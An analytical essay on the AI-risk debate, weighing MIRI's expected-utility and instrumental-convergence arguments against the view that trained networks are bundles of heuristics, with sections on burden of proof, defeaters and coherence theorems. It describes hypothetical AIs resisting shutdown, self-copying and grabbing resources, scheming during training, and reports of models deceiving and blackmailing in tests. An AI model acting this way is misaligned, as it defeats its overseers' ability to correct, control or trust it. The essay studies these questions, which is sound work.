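# Who bears the burden of proof: expected-utility arguments for AI doom and the case that trained networks are bundles of heuristics

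## The two positions and what a burden of proof is

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence that keeps acting as people want, even once it outperforms them. Some researchers expect attempts to solve it to fail, and everyone to die as a result. The best-known proponent of this view is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its research leadership puts the likelihood of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Other researchers think the danger is much smaller, or that nobody has shown it to be so large.

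Much of the disagreement is about what a capable AI would be like. Expected-utility pessimists reason from an idealized agent, devised by economists, that always picks the action with the best average result. Heuristic-agent optimists answer that companies build neural networks, and that a trained network is a collection of learned rules of thumb (heuristics), each of which operates only in some situations. The optimists want proof that the ideal describes trained networks, and the pessimists want a mathematical account of heuristic agents to replace it. Neither side has a theory that the other accepts, so they keep arguing about who has to prove what.

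### Utility and the maximizer

A utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, explains the idea with fruit in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose an agent values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to take its apple and flip a coin, giving the agent one orange on heads or three plums on tails. Either result is worth more than the apple, so the agent should accept.

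If the tails prize is instead a single plum, tails would leave the agent worse off than if it had kept the apple, so it needs a way to weigh the good result against the bad one. The usual way is to calculate expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For a fair coin, that gives ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.25, which is more than the apple's 1, so the agent trades. For a bent coin that lands heads only one time in four, the sum is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.5 = 0.875, so the agent keeps its apple. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that calculates this sum for every available action and takes the one with the highest sum.

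Doubling all the numbers, or adding a million to each, would leave every choice the same, so their absolute sizes have no meaning. Utility is also different from money. A maximizer offered either a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million can rightly take the certain million if the further $4 million would improve its life by less than one-ninth as much as the first million would. A utility function, the rule that assigns the numbers, can concern anything, including lives saved, chess games won, or the happiness of strangers.

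An agent can also fit the description without doing any of the arithmetic, and the pessimists' argument relies heavily on this. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as he can with $100 million. If he succeeds, an observer can describe his spending as though he had put a single price on a life (setting aside options too big for what is left of his budget). If no single price fitted, he could save more people by moving money between programmes. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life and refuses every option above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe him equally well, and he need not have thought of either.

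### How engineers train a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has many billions of them. To train a language model, engineers start with random weights, feed in a stretch of text and have the network assign probabilities to what comes next. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly to make the true continuation more probable. The process repeats across an enormous body of mostly human writing. Engineers then use reinforcement learning, in which the network answers questions or attempts tasks. Human judges, a second network that imitates human judges, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, rate the attempts. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated behaviour more likely.

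Engineers choose a network's code, training data and scoring rule, but they don't write its goals in by hand. Whatever tendencies it ends up with form in its weights, which researchers can so far read only partly. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, call this "Grown, Not Crafted" in *Resources for Chapter 2*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Optimists accept the phrase but disagree about what grows. Training uses the score to adjust the weights, which doesn't by itself make the score the network's goal. The network might come to pursue the score, something that went along with it in training, or nothing that deserves to be called a goal.

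### The pessimists' argument

The maximizer entered writing about AI risk largely through the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies even if their goals looked harmless. He summarized the claim in a conference talk that year, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), opens with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers take great care, he says, it will resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Yudkowsky developed the same line of thought over the following decade, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Their combined argument runs roughly as follows.

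1. Powerful AI will pursue goals. Omohundro counts a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, and he does not care whether its makers used neural nets or theorem provers. MIRI's recent formulation is that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior".

2. Inconsistent pursuit of goals is wasteful. A traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose will pay for three taxi rides and finish where he started. Economists and mathematicians have proved a family of theorems that pessimists read as generalizing this: an agent that no utility function describes will somewhere do worse by its own lights.

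3. Whatever makes an AI powerful will also remove the waste. Omohundro observes that markets and natural selection punish only the weaknesses that some competitor is exploiting at the time, whereas an AI able to redesign itself could look for all of them in advance. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article from the website where Yudkowsky published much of this work, needs no self-redesign. Programmers who see their system paying for circular taxi rides will fix it, and reinforcement learning will favour versions that do not. A sufficiently capable system will therefore look to human observers like an expected-utility maximizer.

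4. Maximizers with very different goals want many of the same things along the way. A chess robot that someone has switched off wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent the switching off. It also has a reason to keep its utility function as it is, and to gather energy and matter. The usual name for this is instrumental convergence.

5. Nobody knows how to make sure that the goals are good ones. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* makes the point with birth control. Human desires added up to reproductive success in the ancestral environment, and then people invented contraception, which showed that they had never been aiming at reproductive success itself. If an AI's targets likewise differ from those its makers trained for, and it is more capable than they are, it will use the world's resources for its own ends. It need bear no malice, as Yudkowsky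 and Soares stress in *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site; indifference is enough.

The original texts hedge more than this outline does. Omohundro describes his drives as tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The Arbital article allows that the argument probably doesn't apply to some highly capable designs, such as a system whose capability comes from running fixed algorithms with a lot of computing power and that cannot modify itself. The article also warns against safety plans that would fail catastrophically if advanced AI turned out not to be coherent in this sense.

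MIRI built a research programme, agent foundations, around the same ideal. Its questions are mathematical: how a reasoner should assign probabilities to a theorem it has not had time to prove, how an agent should choose when its surroundings contain copies of itself, how it should decide whether to trust a successor cleverer than it is, and whether anyone can write down a utility function under which an agent would let people switch it off. The maximizer is attractive partly for practical reasons, since it is precise enough to prove things about and has little reason to rebuild itself as something else. Critics think it is the wrong kind of agent to study. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* predicts that most of the work will be useless for aligning powerful systems, because those systems will be of a different type, and suspects that the focus on maximizers set the field back.

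### The optimists' argument

Optimists argue from the training process. Gradient descent strengthens whatever computations lowered the prediction error or earned reward, in the circumstances where they did so. It never installs a ranking of possible futures. Optimists therefore expect a trained network to have many partial tendencies, each triggered by particular contexts. Shard theory, which applies the same picture to human values, is the most developed version of this view. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* points out that humans and all other animals lack the strong coherence that the pessimists' model requires, and that deep learning seems unlikely to produce it either.

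On this view, therefore, we can infer little about what a network wants from the objective used to train it. A language model predicts text extremely well, but this doesn't show that it wants text to be easy to predict. If it did, a model told that it could influence its future training data should ask for the most predictable text available. Optimists report that models instead choose whatever suits the role the prompt has given them. They often compare this to water, which settles at the lowest level it can reach but doesn't dig out a lakebed to get lower.

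Optimists also reject the comparison with evolution. Pessimists cite ice cream, which did not exist when human tastes evolved but which people now choose over the foods those tastes evolved for. Optimists explain this causally. Evolution built a reward circuit that responds to sugar and fat, and when someone eats ice cream, the circuit fires and makes that person more inclined to seek it out again. The lesson they draw is to avoid rewarding an AI for bad behaviour, though they concede that this is not easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they do not know. Optimists also argue that evolution could adjust only the genome, which sets up the brain's learning process, and could not directly change what any individual learned. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness to value. Engineers can directly adjust what an AI has learned, and the AI has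 already picked up the concept of human values from its training text.

The last part of the case is about data. Developers can most easily instil behaviour they have many examples of, and human writing is full of people acting on human values. Yudkowsky has proposed, as a test, getting an AI to copy a strawberry, cell for cell, without destroying the world. Optimists find this test strange because there are no examples of anyone doing it and nobody's values centre on it. They would train a system on broad aims, such as following instructions, and then ask it to copy the strawberry. They see alignment as a series of engineering problems, some of them hard, with tools that improve along with the systems, and they think extinction is unlikely.

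A pessimist can accept that a fair amount of this describes present models and still expect the next ones to differ. Goal-directed systems are economically useful, and MIRI notes that the leading AI companies are trying to build them.

### Burden of proof

In law, a burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence leaves a question open. Common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, distinguish two burdens that ordinary speech treats as one. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, describe the burden of production as a duty to bring enough evidence to make something a live issue. The standard is low, on some accounts a "scintilla", and if a party fails to meet it, the judge rules against that party on the point before any jury considers it. The burden of persuasion applies once all the evidence is in. Whoever carries it must convince the jury,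 or the judge where there is no jury, that the claim is more probable than not in a civil case, or true beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal one.

In a civil case the two burdens usually fall on the same party. A man who sues on a contract must bring evidence that he made an offer and that the defendant accepted it, and must then show that this is more probable than not. If the defendant replies that she was insane at the time, she bears both burdens for that claim, so he wins if the evidence on her sanity is evenly balanced. In a murder trial the burdens can fall on different parties. The prosecution does not have to anticipate every defence, so the accused must bring some evidence of self-defence before the court will consider it. Once he has, the prosecution must persuade the jury that he did not act in self-defence.

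Prakken and Sartor distinguish both of these from a tactical burden, which no law assigns. It falls on whichever party would probably lose if the proceedings stopped now, and it can shift repeatedly. When people in the AI debate say the burden has shifted, they can usually claim only that the tactical burden has. A good argument gives the other side a reason to answer, but it does not change who loses if the matter stays unresolved. An argument's failure to persuade also does not establish the opposite conclusion. A jury that doubts the prosecution's case need not believe the accused innocent, and similarly, a sceptic who finds the pessimists' argument inadequate has not shown that alignment is easy.

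Outside the courts, the familiar rule is that whoever makes a claim must support it. The rule guards against arguing from ignorance, which means treating a claim as true because nobody has refuted it. Someone makes this mistake if they conclude that advanced AI will be a maximizer because no one has proved it won't be, or that we are safe because no one has proved it will be. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) acknowledges that how far legal procedure can help with burdens in everyday argument is disputed.

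The rule doesn't settle this dispute, because both sides assert something. Pessimists assert that capable AI will behave like a maximizer and that this will probably be fatal. Optimists assert that training produces bundles of heuristics and that such systems are fairly easy to align. Each side can present its own claim as mere doubt about the other's, which makes the burden seem to fall on the other side. Courts avoid this problem because one party brings the case and the law specifies in advance what that party has to establish, but nobody has assigned the burden in advance here.

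Two questions remain, and the first is who must provide a formal theory. Yudkowsky argues that expected utility is supported by many theorems, that no competing framework has comparable support, and that people who reject it should therefore say what they would replace it with. The optimists reply that theorems about an ideal agent support conclusions about neural networks only if the networks are close enough to the ideal, and that the people drawing those conclusions must first show that they are.

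The other question is how much an informal mechanistic account, a causal story about how training shapes what a network computes, should count against a formal argument. The conclusion of a formal argument follows from its premises, but the premises may be false of every machine anyone builds. The mechanistic account is about networks that people actually train, but it is loose enough that its supporters may be able to fit it to almost any behaviour after the fact.

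## Separating the claims each side makes

Neither question has an answer yet, because each position is made up of several claims, and establishing one may not support the others. Proving that capable agents must be consistent would not show that training gives them bad goals. Even if today's networks run on heuristics, later ones might not, and networks that do could still be dangerous. Several prominent participants accept part of a position and reject the rest.

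### What the pessimists claim

1. Capable agents will be representable as expected-utility maximizers.
2. Training will give them goals about outcomes in the world.
3. Those goals will differ at least slightly from what people want, and a slight difference will be catastrophic.
4. We can say all this with high confidence.

An AI could fit a utility function without having goals about the world. A utility function can concern anything, so even an AI that cared only about answering each question truthfully, whatever happened afterwards, would have one. An AI could also have goals about the world for reasons unrelated to the theorems. The research group AI Impacts lists three reasons to expect superhuman systems to be goal-directed: goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, training may produce it unintentionally, and coherence arguments may imply that somewhat goal-directed systems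 will become more so. A critic who refuted the coherence arguments would still have to address the first two reasons.

The claim about wrong goals covers two worries, both raised in MIRI's *The Problem*, which gives the 90% figure. One is a near miss, in which developers give an AI some of our goals and it pursues them at the expense of the ones they left out. The other is that the AI ends up with a goal unrelated to the intended one. MIRI considers this the more fundamental problem, because developers have no method for putting any particular goal into a system. An optimist who showed that people could survive a near miss would answer only the lesser worry.

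Confidence is also a separate matter. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, who said he would tell governments that there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. On another occasion he put the existential risk above 50%. Someone could hold either of these alarming estimates and still think that 90% goes beyond the evidence. One reader of *The Problem* objected to its reasoning about how quickly AI would pass from near-human ability to superintelligence, but would have been less critical if *The Problem* had concluded only that AI looks extremely dangerous and our survival uncertain.

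### What the optimists and sceptics claim

1. Trained networks are bundles of heuristics now.
2. They will remain so as capability grows.
3. That makes them safer.

Researchers can investigate the first claim by examining existing systems, but the second is a forecast. The third would need an argument even if the forecast were certain, because some heuristics are dangerous.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts something close to the optimists' description of present networks but still worries about them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he reports that models pick up a vast range of humanlike motivations from human writing and do not single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He argues that such a system might still turn against people. It might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals, or conclude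 that it is playing a video game that it wins by killing everyone else. He also says that models become more coherent over long periods as they get more capable, which counts somewhat against the optimists' forecast.

Amodei thinks pessimists have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and he denies that theory alone makes misalignment even probable. But he also rejects the view that an AI trained to follow instructions is as unable to turn on us as a robot vacuum cleaner, because tests have already found deception and blackmail. His company sells these systems, so he has an interest in concluding that building them is defensible, but readers can assess his reasons without trusting him.

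The philosopher David Thorstad takes a similar position on a narrower question. *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to theorems that other researchers have offered as formal support for the claim that artificial agents will probably seek power. If all five succeeded, we would have less reason to expect AI to seek power, but we would not have learned that it won't.

### Undercutting and rebutting an argument

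The philosopher John Pollock worked out the distinction that separates sceptics from optimists. In *Defeasible Reasoning* he starts from the observation that most good reasoning justifies its conclusion without guaranteeing it. New information (a "defeater") can require us to give up the conclusion even though we still believe the premises.

Suppose you have seen many swans, all of them white, and conclude that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that some are not. His word is a rebutting defeater, because it gives you a reason to think your conclusion false. Then Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support that Herbert's word provided. It isn't evidence about the colour of swans, since Herbert may have been right by accident. Pollock also gives the example of an object that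 looks red under a red lamp. Learning about the lamp means that you can't tell the object's colour by looking, but it doesn't suggest that the object is some other colour, since red objects look red in red light too.

A critic with good reason to think that theorems about ideal agents don't carry over to neural networks does not need a rival theory of neural networks, just as Simon does not need his own theory of swans. But the critic does need that reason. The bare possibility of a red lamp is no reason to distrust your eyes, and similarly, "you can't prove it" is no objection to the pessimists' argument until someone identifies the step that fails.

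An objection can also attack a premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes a man who believes his computer has a hardware fault because his wife told him that Peter, an expert, thinks so. He then learns that the opinion came from John, who knows little about computers. He no longer has a reason for his belief, though the computer may still be faulty. In the AI dispute, rejecting an axiom behind a theorem attacks a premise, while objecting that the theorem fails to describe trained networks is an undercutting objection. Good evidence that very capable systems will be harmless would be a rebuttal, and only this third kind of objection is a reason to feel safe.

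A sceptic can doubt the argument for doom without rebutting it, but an optimist predicts that AI will be fairly safe and so needs an account of how future systems will behave. That account need not be mathematical, but it must explain why the heuristics would persist and why they would be benign.

### Two passages, sentence by sentence

The table below goes through seven consecutive sentences from the part of *The Problem* in which MIRI argues that superintelligent AI will pursue goals.

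| The sentence, paraphrased | The claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Pursuing a goal is not enough for superintelligence, or the chess program Stockfish would be one. | None; it limits the claim about goals |
| It is close to necessary, because long, complex tasks take both skill at planning and a disposition to use that skill. | AI will have goals about outcomes |
| AIs smarter than humans are therefore very likely to keep returning to particular targets, whatever gets in the way. | AI will have goals about outcomes; "very likely" adds a claim about confidence |
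| This is good if the goals are good and extremely dangerous if developers did not intend them. | Wrong goals are catastrophic |
| If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, people in the way are obstacles, just as a wall would be. | Wrong goals are catastrophic |
| The persistence that makes an AI useful will also make it want to stop people interfering. | Wrong goals are catastrophic |
| That may be only a nuisance in a weak AI, but it is an enormous problem in one smarter than humans. | Wrong goals are catastrophic |

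The passage doesn't mention utility functions or axioms of rational choice, so a critic could refute every coherence theorem without weakening it. The argument is more vulnerable where it moves from persistence at a task to resistance against people. MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome. A programming system might fit that definition, work around every bug for a month, and never consider anything beyond the code, including whether someone might switch it off. MIRI needs a reason to think that such a system would be rare or would not stay that way. The passage also doesn't establish that an AI's goals will be wrong, which MIRI argues separately.

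The optimists' passage comes from Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory. His memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) is mostly about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training because it is waiting for a chance to pursue its own aims. One argument for expecting scheming relies on counting. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still score well in training, whereas an honest system needs fairly specific goals. There are more possible schemers than honest systems, so training will probably produce a schemer.

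Turner answers with an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who apply the same reasoning to ordinary learning. Of the functions that fit a network's training examples, far more fail on new examples than get them right. If counting these functions predicted what training produces, networks would hardly ever learn anything general. Yet a network trained on a sample of four-digit additions learns to do additions it has never seen, so counting is a bad way to make the prediction. Turner says explicitly that this does not prove scheming impossible, so it is an undercutting objection.

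Turner writes that once we discard the counting argument, the probability of scheming "plummets substantially". This goes beyond undercutting an argument to making a prediction about AI. The prediction follows for a reader who thought scheming unlikely before hearing the counting argument, but a reader with other reasons to expect scheming should lower the probability by less. Turner mentions one family of such reasons, arguments from simplicity, without answering them.

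In his next two sentences, he says that the threat looks very different if we don't expect schemers. Developers could rely more on experiments, would not need to understand networks well enough to rule out the worst case, and could more easily use AI as a tool. These sentences support the claim that AI will be safer, provided his first sentence is right. In the fourth, he concedes that things might still go badly, and in the fifth he repeats that the absence of schemers would make a great difference. None of the five sentences supports the claim that networks are bundles of heuristics or will remain so.

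The memo is also narrower than its title suggests, because Turner sets aside systems that companies deliberately train to be autonomous agents. A reader asked him about very long reinforcement learning on varied tasks, continued until an AI pursues outcomes in all sorts of situations. Turner agreed that this could be "a very bad idea", though he did not think it obviously led to doom. MIRI's passage is about AI that can carry out long projects in the real world, which is the purpose of that kind of training. The two passages therefore contradict each other much less than Turner's and MIRI's reputations suggest.

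### Beliefs that outlive their premises

Turner also complains that people respond to objections like his by agreeing that a concept was mistaken but keeping the beliefs they formed by using it. For instance, someone might grant that no real mind searches through every possible plan, yet still expect AI to find the one bizarre plan that only such a search would turn up.

Turner's memo traces one such mistake to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that tries to maximize its reward, and concluded that the method looked unpromising for building safe AI. Turner calls the premise nonsense, because reward in modern training controls how strongly the algorithm adjusts the weights, and points out that reinforcement learning became one of the best available tools for making language models behave. He thinks related mistakes still influence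 which safety methods researchers work on and which regulations they propose. He includes himself in this criticism, since he spent thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking that he now regards as misdirected, and he says he had to rederive much of his outlook.

Pollock's theory supports the principle behind the complaint. As Koons (2021) summarizes it in *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning*, a conclusion is defeated when a step it immediately rests on is defeated. But Pollock also holds that a conclusion stands if at least one undefeated argument supports it. A pessimist who gives up the coherence argument may therefore still expect goal-directed AI because companies will pay for it, if that was reason enough on its own. To check, we can ask how confident they would have been if they had never heard of the coherence argument. If they say 90% both with and without it, either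 the argument never affected their confidence or they have not really given it up.

Turner's evidence that people fail this check comes from his own arguments with them, so it is hard to know how common the failure is. Optimists can fail it too. Anyone who stopped worrying because chatbots seemed to have no aims of their own should reconsider that belief once companies train the same networks to work as agents.

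### Two mistaken inferences

Optimists argue from ignorance when they treat an unproved danger as a disproved one. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the magazine *Reason*, headlined *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, opens by saying that the book supports an extraordinary claim with thought experiments and unexamined premises. If the review is right, the book has failed to show that AI will kill us, but that doesn't establish the headline's claim that it won't. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) opens with much the same complaint, that the book lacks the evidence its title would lead one to expect. AI could still be very dangerous even if that complaint is entirely correct.

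MIRI's *The Problem* warns against a version of this mistake, correctly pointing out that our inability to predict what a superintelligence would do doesn't make good outcomes as likely as bad ones. But the reason it gives is that most possible goals would be very bad for us, which is another counting argument. Training does not pick goals at random, any more than it picks functions at random. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* supplies part of the missing argument by arguing that an AI's behaviour leaves many details of its goals unsettled. A pessimist would still have to show that training tends to settle those details in ways that are bad for us.

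Pessimists make the corresponding mistake if they treat a theory as proved because nobody has offered a better one. When a critic finds a specific fault in an argument, the lack of an alternative doesn't repair it. Yudkowsky's demand that critics say what they would put in place of expected utility is therefore unfair to a sceptic who has found such a fault, but fair to an optimist, who has predicted how future AI will behave and should be able to explain the basis for that prediction.

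## Checking what the expected-utility theorems prove

The coherence argument is that a capable AI will look like an expected-utility maximizer because anything else would be wasteful. It relies on theorems that anyone can look up. The main objection is that these theorems prove something other than this claim, not that their proofs contain errors.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known theorem is by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. L ≽ M means that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M. The agent strictly prefers L, written L ≻ M, if L ≽ M holds but M ≽ L does not, and it is indifferent if both hold. The theorem needs four axioms,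 in which pL + (1 − p)N stands for getting L with probability p and N otherwise.

1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, so L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them alone. If L ≻ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ≻ pM + (1 − p)N for every p above 0 and up to 1.
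4. Continuity: nothing is so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. If L ≻ M ≻ N, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns numbers to outcomes so that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where L(ω) is the probability of outcome ω in lottery L. Each sum is an expected utility, so the agent ranks lotteries as a maximizer would. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey meant to recruit mathematicians to the field, adds the usual rider that u is unique except that au + b, for any positive a, does equally well.

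The proof turns preferences into numbers. Suppose an agent's best outcome is an orange and its worst is a plum. Completeness and continuity guarantee that some chance of the orange, with the plum otherwise, is exactly as good to the agent as an apple. If that chance is one in three, the apple's utility is ⅓ on a scale that gives the plum 0 and the orange 1. Independence then lets us replace the apple with that one-in-three chance in any more complicated lottery. Doing the same for every outcome reduces each lottery to a single probability of getting the orange, and transitivity ensures that the agent prefers the lottery with the higher probability.

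The theorem doesn't involve trades, losses or the passage of time. If an agent breaks an axiom, no utility function represents its preferences, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent is worse off as a result. Levine counts the theorem among the "coherence theorems", but he gives a separate reason to expect agents to behave like maximizers, which is that an agent with circular preferences will pay to make trades that bring it back to where it started.

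### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. The agent starts with an apple and a dollar, and will pay a cent for any swap it likes.

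| Trade | Fruit afterwards | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Apple | $1.00 |
| Apple for quince | Quince | $0.99 |
| Quince for pear | Pear | $0.98 |
| Pear for apple | Apple | $0.97 |

The agent has its apple back and is three cents poorer. After 33 rounds it has one cent left, which it spends on a quince. It could have had a quince and 99 cents by stopping after one trade.

Sensible rules of thumb can produce a cycle like this. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar, and who takes the cup with less sugar when two cups taste the same. He can tell three lumps from one, and prefers the sweeter cup. He therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

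A money pump that works only on an agent that fails to look ahead shows little about the agent's preferences. If the fruit trader knows that exactly these three offers are coming, it can reason backwards. Once it held the pear, it would pay to swap it for the apple, so trading the quince for the pear would leave it with the apple, which it likes less than the quince. It therefore buys the quince, refuses the pear, and leaves with something it prefers to what it brought.

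Gustafsson reorders the offers so that the agent loses money because it looks ahead. The agent holds an apple, and an exploiter first asks for a cent to go away. If the agent refuses, he will offer a pear for the apple, and if it refuses that, a quince for the apple. The agent knows that it would accept the quince, so it would take the pear, which it prefers to a quince. But it would rather keep the apple and lose a cent than end up with a pear, so it pays the cent, even though it could have kept the apple for free by refusing every offer. With a longer series of offers, the same reasoning can cost it over $1 million.

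In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes a money pump for agents that break the independence axiom. In experiments, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both preferences. If u($0) is zero, the first preference means u($1m) > 0.9 u($5m), and halving both sides gives 0.5 u($1m) > 0.45 u($5m), which contradicts the second. To exploit someone with these preferences, a person offers her a coin toss. Heads pays nothing, and tails pays either the certain million or the 90% gamble, depending on how a switch is set. Before the toss, she pays a cent to move the switch from the million to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, she pays another cent to move it back.

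Someone who foresaw the second payment would refuse to make the first, so this pump has the same weakness as the simple fruit cycle. Yudkowsky doesn't claim otherwise. In a footnote, he calls the essay's demonstrations "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", and he refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for an actual theorem.

### Thornley's objection

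In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the theorems that writers on AI safety had cited and concluded that no theorem shows that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless a utility function represents it. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What the coherence argument still lacks |
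|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences that satisfy the four axioms have an expected-utility representation | Any mention of losses |
| Savage | Much the same, with the agent's probabilities worked out from its preferences | Any mention of losses |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another representation of this kind | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book arguments | A bookmaker can sell an agent bets that are sure to lose if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Any constraint on preferences |
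| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any mention of losses or preferences |
| Complete class | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some assignment of probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

Wald's theorem comes closest because it concerns dominated strategies. Suppose that taking an umbrella scores 8 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't, leaving it at home scores 0 and 10, and holding a newspaper over your head scores 4 and 4. The umbrella dominates the newspaper, so the newspaper is never the best choice, whatever the chance of rain. Taking the umbrella is best if the chance of rain is above 5 in 13, and leaving it at home is best if the chance is below that. But we could assign these scores only by assuming that the agent can rank every result against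 every other, including getting wet against carrying an umbrella, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that can't.

Thornley thinks the mistake goes back to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so had no argument for it.

Completeness requires that an agent faced with any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. But an agent that has to choose may do neither. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. If she has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and can't say which she prefers, adding a dollar to the egg may not help her decide. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that people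 have such gaps, and wrote that it might be more realistic to allow for them.

The agent prefers the egg with the dollar (A) to the egg alone (A−), and does not rank the album (B) against either. No utility function fits these preferences. If the lack of a preference meant equal utility, A and A− would both have the same utility as B, and therefore as each other, but the agent prefers A.

An exploiter could profit from the gap. Suppose the agent has A and the exploiter offers B for it. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept. If the exploiter then offers A− for B, the agent may accept again, which would leave it a dollar worse off than when it started.

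Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. When the agent swapped A for B, it turned down A, and A− is worse than A, so it keeps B. It gives up nothing by keeping B, since it never preferred A− to B. This rule protects the agent from every money pump of this kind.

The rule also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can see which offers are coming. Suppose the agent has passed up A and must now choose between B and C, where the rule forbids B because it is worse than A, and C is worse than B. Then both options are worse than A, so an agent that looks ahead would have stayed with A.

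Gustafsson takes completeness for granted when he builds money pumps for the other three axioms, so a problem with the argument for completeness affects those pumps too. Even if preferences are complete, he claims only "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity.

### The complaint that the objection is verbal

Thornley summed up his findings by saying that there are no coherence theorems. Many commenters objected to the wording, saying that the theorems plainly exist and concern coherence, and that he had defined the term so that nothing could satisfy it. Several preferred Yudkowsky's looser description, in which a coherence theorem links avoiding some kind of self-defeat to some kind of consistency.

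Thornley replied that the commenters could use the words however they liked. They may be right about the label, and there are theorems that fit the loose description, but those theorems don't support the conclusion that capable agents will be utility maximizers. Thornley had failed to find a theorem strong enough to support that conclusion.

One critic also said completeness seemed reasonable, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, useful system without it. Thornley said he was working on it, but he didn't need to give an example, because he had already shown where the support for a premise failed. One of his defenders went further and argued that complete preferences are a small fraction of all the partial rankings an agent might have. This counting argument assumes that training picks rankings at random, which is the flaw Belrose and Pope found in similar arguments.

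A better reply is that nobody watching the agent would notice its preferential gaps. Suppose the agent remembers every option it has turned down, and has chosen B over A once and A over B another time. From then on it will refuse both A− and a slightly worsened B. It then seems to an observer to value A and B equally and the worsened versions less, and a utility function can describe that.

But this utility function depends on which offers came first. If the agent had begun with several choices between A− and B, it would have seemed at that stage to value them equally. An observer can therefore fit a utility function to the agent's past choices but could not have used it to predict them, which is what pessimists need the theory to do.

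### Whether a refused option still matters

Gustafsson's book came out before Thornley's objection, but in it he considers and rejects a similar defence. He argues that once the agent holds B, A is gone, and having turned it down is a sunk cost. The rational choice should depend only on what the agent can still get, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. If it is correct, the agent may rationally take A− over B, and its mistake was giving up A.

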